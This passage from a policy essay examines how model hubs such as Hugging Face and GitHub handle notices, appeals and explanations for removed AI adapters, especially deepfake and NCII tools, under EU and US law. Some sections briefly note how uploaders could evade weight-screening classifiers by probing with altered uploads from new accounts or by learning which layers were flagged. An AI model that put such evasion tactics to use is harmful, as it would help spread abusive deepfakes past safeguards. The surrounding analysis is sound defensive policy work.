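1. **Terms.** The hub explains what it restricts and how, including its use of algorithms and human review. If it screens weights, its terms have to disclose that. It must also apply its rules objectively and proportionately.
2. **Notice.** Anyone can report illegal content electronically. The form has to let people give the exact location, an explanation of why the content is illegal, their name and contact details, and a statement of good faith. People reporting child sexual abuse offences don't have to give a name.
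3. **Reasons.** If the hub restricts an upload, even by ranking it lower, it tells the uploader which law or rule applies, what facts it relied on, whether software was involved, and how to contest the decision.
4. **Complaint.** The uploader has at least six months to complain, free of charge. So does someone whose report the hub rejected. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the hub cannot leave it to software alone.
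5. **Outside settlement.** Either of them can then go to a certified dispute settlement body. Its decision isn't binding, but the hub pays the fees if it loses.

Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, says the Act's explanations and appeals have led to millions of wrongly removed items being restored. Virkkunen (2026) did not give the total number of removals, so we can't calculate an error rate from this figure. Most of the items presumably came from social media.

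The second step works better for posts than for models. In law, a notice gives the host knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A host can recognise a fake nude photograph of the presenter by looking at it, but can't tell what "Style test 4" produces by looking at the numbers in the file. Gorwa and Veale doubt that a complaint would meet the standard if checking it required scientific analysis. They suggest that hubs publish templates for "evidence packs" that specify what a complainant should send. For a likeness adapter, the pack might include the file's address, ten photographs, a link to the card that recommends it and a statement that the person did not consent.

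A notice also applies only to files that already exist. Husovec's reading of the Act implies that if somebody uploads a compressed copy of "Style test 4" next week, the presenter has to find the copy and send a new notice, unless the hub looks for copies itself. The Act's notice procedure covers illegal content, not breaches of a hub's own rules. The definition of illegal content includes information connected with an activity that breaks EU law, so the EU's ban on systems that generate NCII may bring more models within the procedure if it covers single adapters.

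### Appeals at Hugging Face and GitHub

According to ConductAtlas's August 2026 copy of Hugging Face's policy, an uploader who disagrees with the company can email its legal address, and EU users can then go to an outside dispute settlement body. The possible penalties include account suspension and termination, but ConductAtlas found no notice periods, no thresholds for moving from one penalty to the next, and no deadline for resolving complaints. Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate more kinds of content as machine learning advances.

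Copyright disputes have a clearer timetable than disputes over alleged deepfakes. If an uploader files a valid counter-notification, the person claiming copyright has "14 U.S. business days to take legal action".

GitHub staff review appeals submitted through a form up to six months after a decision. GitHub may also reinstate people who fix the problem and agree to follow the rules. When attackers are abusing security research, GitHub promises restrictions that are "temporary where feasible" and contacts the project's owners where possible. Temporary restrictions make sense for exploits, which become less dangerous as people install the update that blocks them. A likeness adapter will be just as harmful next year, so a temporary restriction would only postpone the harm.

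Reinstating a model after a fix is also awkward. The uploader of "Style test 4" could delete the recommendation from the other adapter's card and ask for both adapters back. This would remove the evidence of purpose from the site, but the two files would still work together as before. The hub should therefore keep a record of the deleted text and give it as much weight as if it were still posted. If an appeal succeeds because the reviewer made a mistake, the hub should restore the model at its old address and with its old search ranking, since other people's software may depend on it.

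Winning a technical argument can take resources that a hobbyist doesn't have. In October 2020, GitHub removed youtube-dl, a tool for downloading videos, after the American recording industry objected. It restored the tool after a public outcry and legal advice that the software didn't break any copyright protection. It then set up a $1 million defence fund for developers in similar disputes. Gorwa and Veale counted more than forty later cases in which GitHub offered to connect project owners with legal help. They also note that an American copyright counter-notice requires uploaders to identify themselves, which a satirist may be unwilling to do.

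### Explaining a classifier's verdict

If a screen flags an adapter that parents trained on family portraits and the hub removes it, a notice that reads only "Your model broke our rules" gives them no specific claim to contest. Describing the calculation literally, as a weighted sum of thousands of activations or singular-vector entries, would be no better. The parents couldn't use that description in an appeal, but someone designing an evasive adapter might learn from it which layers to alter. Having a language model explain the numbers in words is also risky, given GPT-6 Astra's wrong explanations.

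A useful reason is a claim about the model that its uploader can dispute. The hub could tell the parents that an automated test of the weights classed their adapter as depicting children, that the reviewer found no model card or training record, and which rule the hub therefore suspects was broken. The Digital Services Act requires reasons to be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances and sufficient for the uploader to contest the decision. This seems to allow a hub to withhold the details of a test.

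The parents could reply by supplying their training pictures. The hub could then train a second adapter on them with the same settings and compare its leading directions with those of the removed adapter. A close match would support the parents' account, but the hub would first have to measure how closely an adapter retrained on the complete set of pictures usually matches the original, and an uploader could leave out a few incriminating pictures. This test would also require innocent parents to send photographs of their children to strangers.

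Vague reasons offer less protection against evasion than hubs might hope, because uploaders can test a screen without ever appealing. They can upload altered versions from new accounts and see which ones stay up. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The exact score is worth keeping secret, because an uploader could use it after each attempt to check whether the changes were working. Beyond that, a hub probably gains more from limiting new accounts and repeated uploads than from giving the parents a worse explanation.

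### Checking a test that stays partly secret

If uploaders can't see how a test works, somebody else has to check it for them. One way is to test the model again by a different method. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a prototype that tests browser demos. It gives the demo a picture of a person, then uses one program to check whether the output is sexual and another to check whether the face still matches. The result is easy to explain, and anyone with lawful access to the demo can reproduce it. In August 2026, the prototype found several image-editing demos on Hugging Face that could undress people in pictures.

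Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that their threshold for matching faces is arbitrary. Standard nudity detectors miss some sexualised pictures of clothed people, and the prototype can't detect celebrity deepfakes made without an input picture. They give no error rates, so a hub should not yet settle appeals with the prototype alone. The prototype measures capability, so it could overturn a mistaken claim about what a model does but not a mistaken judgement about why somebody made it. An ordinary outside tester also couldn't use it on the parents' adapter, because prompting the adapter for prohibited images might be a crime.

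The hub could instead show the full test to an outside expert who agrees to keep it confidential. Similarly, in some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees secret evidence and argues on the excluded person's behalf. A well-known weakness is that the advocate generally can't discuss that evidence with the person. An expert who learned that two layers caused the parents' adapter to be flagged might likewise be unable to ask how they trained those layers. Still, the expert could find faults that the parents never would, such as a classifier trained on too few ordinary portraits. The dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act could do this work if they had staff who understood machine learning.

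Published audits of a test's errors would help everyone whose upload it flags, provided the audits report error rates separately for each kind of upload. If a test has 96% recall and a 1% false positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds that an average upload is harmful by 96. But if the test wrongly flags 30% of family-portrait adapters, a flag multiplies the odds for one of those by only 3.2. Parents who uploaded one could cite that figure in an appeal without understanding singular vectors.

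Appeal results are a poor substitute for such an audit. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 3,488 appeals from users, or 42% of those it received. The people who appeal are not a random sample, so this doesn't mean that 42% of its moderation decisions were wrong. In the invented month, reviewers removed 91 harmful models and 20 harmless ones. Suppose that ten uploaders of harmless models appeal and eight succeed, while 27 uploaders of harmful models appeal and one succeeds. The hub would then approve 24% of appeals, although only 18% of its removals were wrong, and 12 harmless models would still be down.

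### The singing Xi Jinping and Joe Biden

A decision can follow a hub's rules and still be unfair if the hub treats similar uploads differently. In November 2023, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that a Hugging Face co-founder had removed one of the Xi models. He said that making a model for "political purposes" broke the licence of the underlying software, and that impersonating someone without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms. The article also reported that the site still hosted models that did essentially the same thing with Joe Biden's voice. Both reasons would seem to apply equally to those models, at least where they used the same software.

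The timing made people suspicious, since Hugging Face had confirmed a few weeks earlier that China was blocking its site. Hugging Face's records did little to resolve the suspicion. It published the request about one Xi model with parts blacked out. After reporters covered Gorwa and Veale's research, it revealed some of the missing text and attributed the request to the rightsholder. It published no request for the second model, whose name referred to Winnie-the-Pooh, a common way of mocking Xi. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had applied pressure.

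A more innocent explanation is that perhaps nobody had complained about a Biden model. A hub that acts mainly on complaints will treat similar models differently whenever people complain about only some of them. But relying on complaints still favours people with the power or money to send them. To prevent this, the hub could search for similar models each time it removes one and apply the same rule to all of them. Automated screening would help, because it can find similar models that nobody reported.

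Consistency alone doesn't determine whether the hub should remove the Biden models or restore the Xi ones. Gorwa and Veale argue that the Xi models could produce legitimate satire. In 2021, a Beijing industry association sent GitHub a similar request about Xi speech synthesisers, and many of the projects named in it were still available in Europe when Gorwa and Veale checked. GitHub also publishes government takedown requests in real time as it processes them, so outsiders can compare how it treats different requests.

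The Digital Services Act's general rules did not apply until February 2024. Today, the uploader of a removed Xi model could ask for a statement of reasons and cite the Biden models in a complaint. The hub would have to handle that complaint without discrimination.

### Reporting a model as its victim

If the presenter uses the report button on the page for "Style test 4", it opens a discussion that anyone can read, including people looking for this kind of adapter. By contrast, the moderation team privately reviews reports of rude comments, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. A company spokesperson told Transformer in 2025 that people could email its safety address instead, but the presenter would have to know that the address exists.

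A private complaint form for victims would be a simple improvement. The hub could suspend downloads while it checked whether the model reproduces the complainant's likeness, and withhold the complainant's name from the uploader unless the case could not proceed without it. The hub should also tell the complainant the result and allow them to challenge it. Mozilla accepts appeals from both users and reporters, and notifies both when a reporter's appeal succeeds.

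Publicity currently seems to work better than the report button, though not reliably. In June 2026, almost a year after its reporting prompted removals, Transformer found that Hugging Face still hosted many deepfake tools, including more than a dozen from one user that targeted people in and around politics. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still had accounts, though some or all of their files were gone. A schoolteacher would also find it much harder than a television presenter to interest a reporter in her case.

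On 30 July 2026, two days after Bouchaud and Semenzin published their audit of Hugging Face's demos, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue. Hassan is the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee. In the letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), she asked how Hugging Face reviewed image-editing tools before they became public and what it had done since the audit. She also asked how many tools the company had identified as able to make NCII, how many it had removed, and how a person depicted in such images could notify the company.

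Hassan asked for answers by 20 August. No reply appears to be public, and such a letter doesn't legally oblige a company to answer. The two counts would be especially useful because together they would show whether Hugging Face looks for these tools or waits for reports.

Hassan also asked about the company's reported position that it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Bouchaud and Faddoul reply that 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing demos run on Gradio, a common framework that lets other programs send requests to a demo. An automated tester could therefore check most of them. This doesn't quite refute the company's position, since testing a demo once is much easier than filtering everything its visitors type. But a hub that can't filter every prompt could still test demos and disable those that fail.

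France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the audit's findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). If Hugging Face has fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, national regulators such as Arcom, rather than the Commission, are responsible for enforcing the Digital Services Act against it.

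### Whether the Take It Down Act covers models

The American Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has required websites that mainly host user-generated content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. This duty goes further than the one created by a notice under the Digital Services Act, although a cropped or compressed copy may not count as identical.

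A model hub could well be a website of this kind, and uploaders can put sample pictures on a model's page. If the page for "Style test 4" showed a fake nude of the presenter, she could demand its removal within 48 hours.

The Act's removal duty may not cover the adapter itself, because it applies to an "intimate visual depiction". Under the older federal definition that the Act relies on, a visual depiction includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". A lawyer could argue that this covers an adapter, much as Gorwa and Veale argue that similar wording in UK law covers some models. But the depiction must also show an identifiable person naked or in a sexual act. The argument looks weak for "Style test 4", which was trained on clothed photographs and contains no particular picture. Transformer reported in June 2026 that the United States had not explicitly banned the distribution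 of such tools.

The presenter could therefore use the Act against each fake picture on every site where it appears. But to get the adapter removed in the United States, she would probably have to rely on the hub's own rules.
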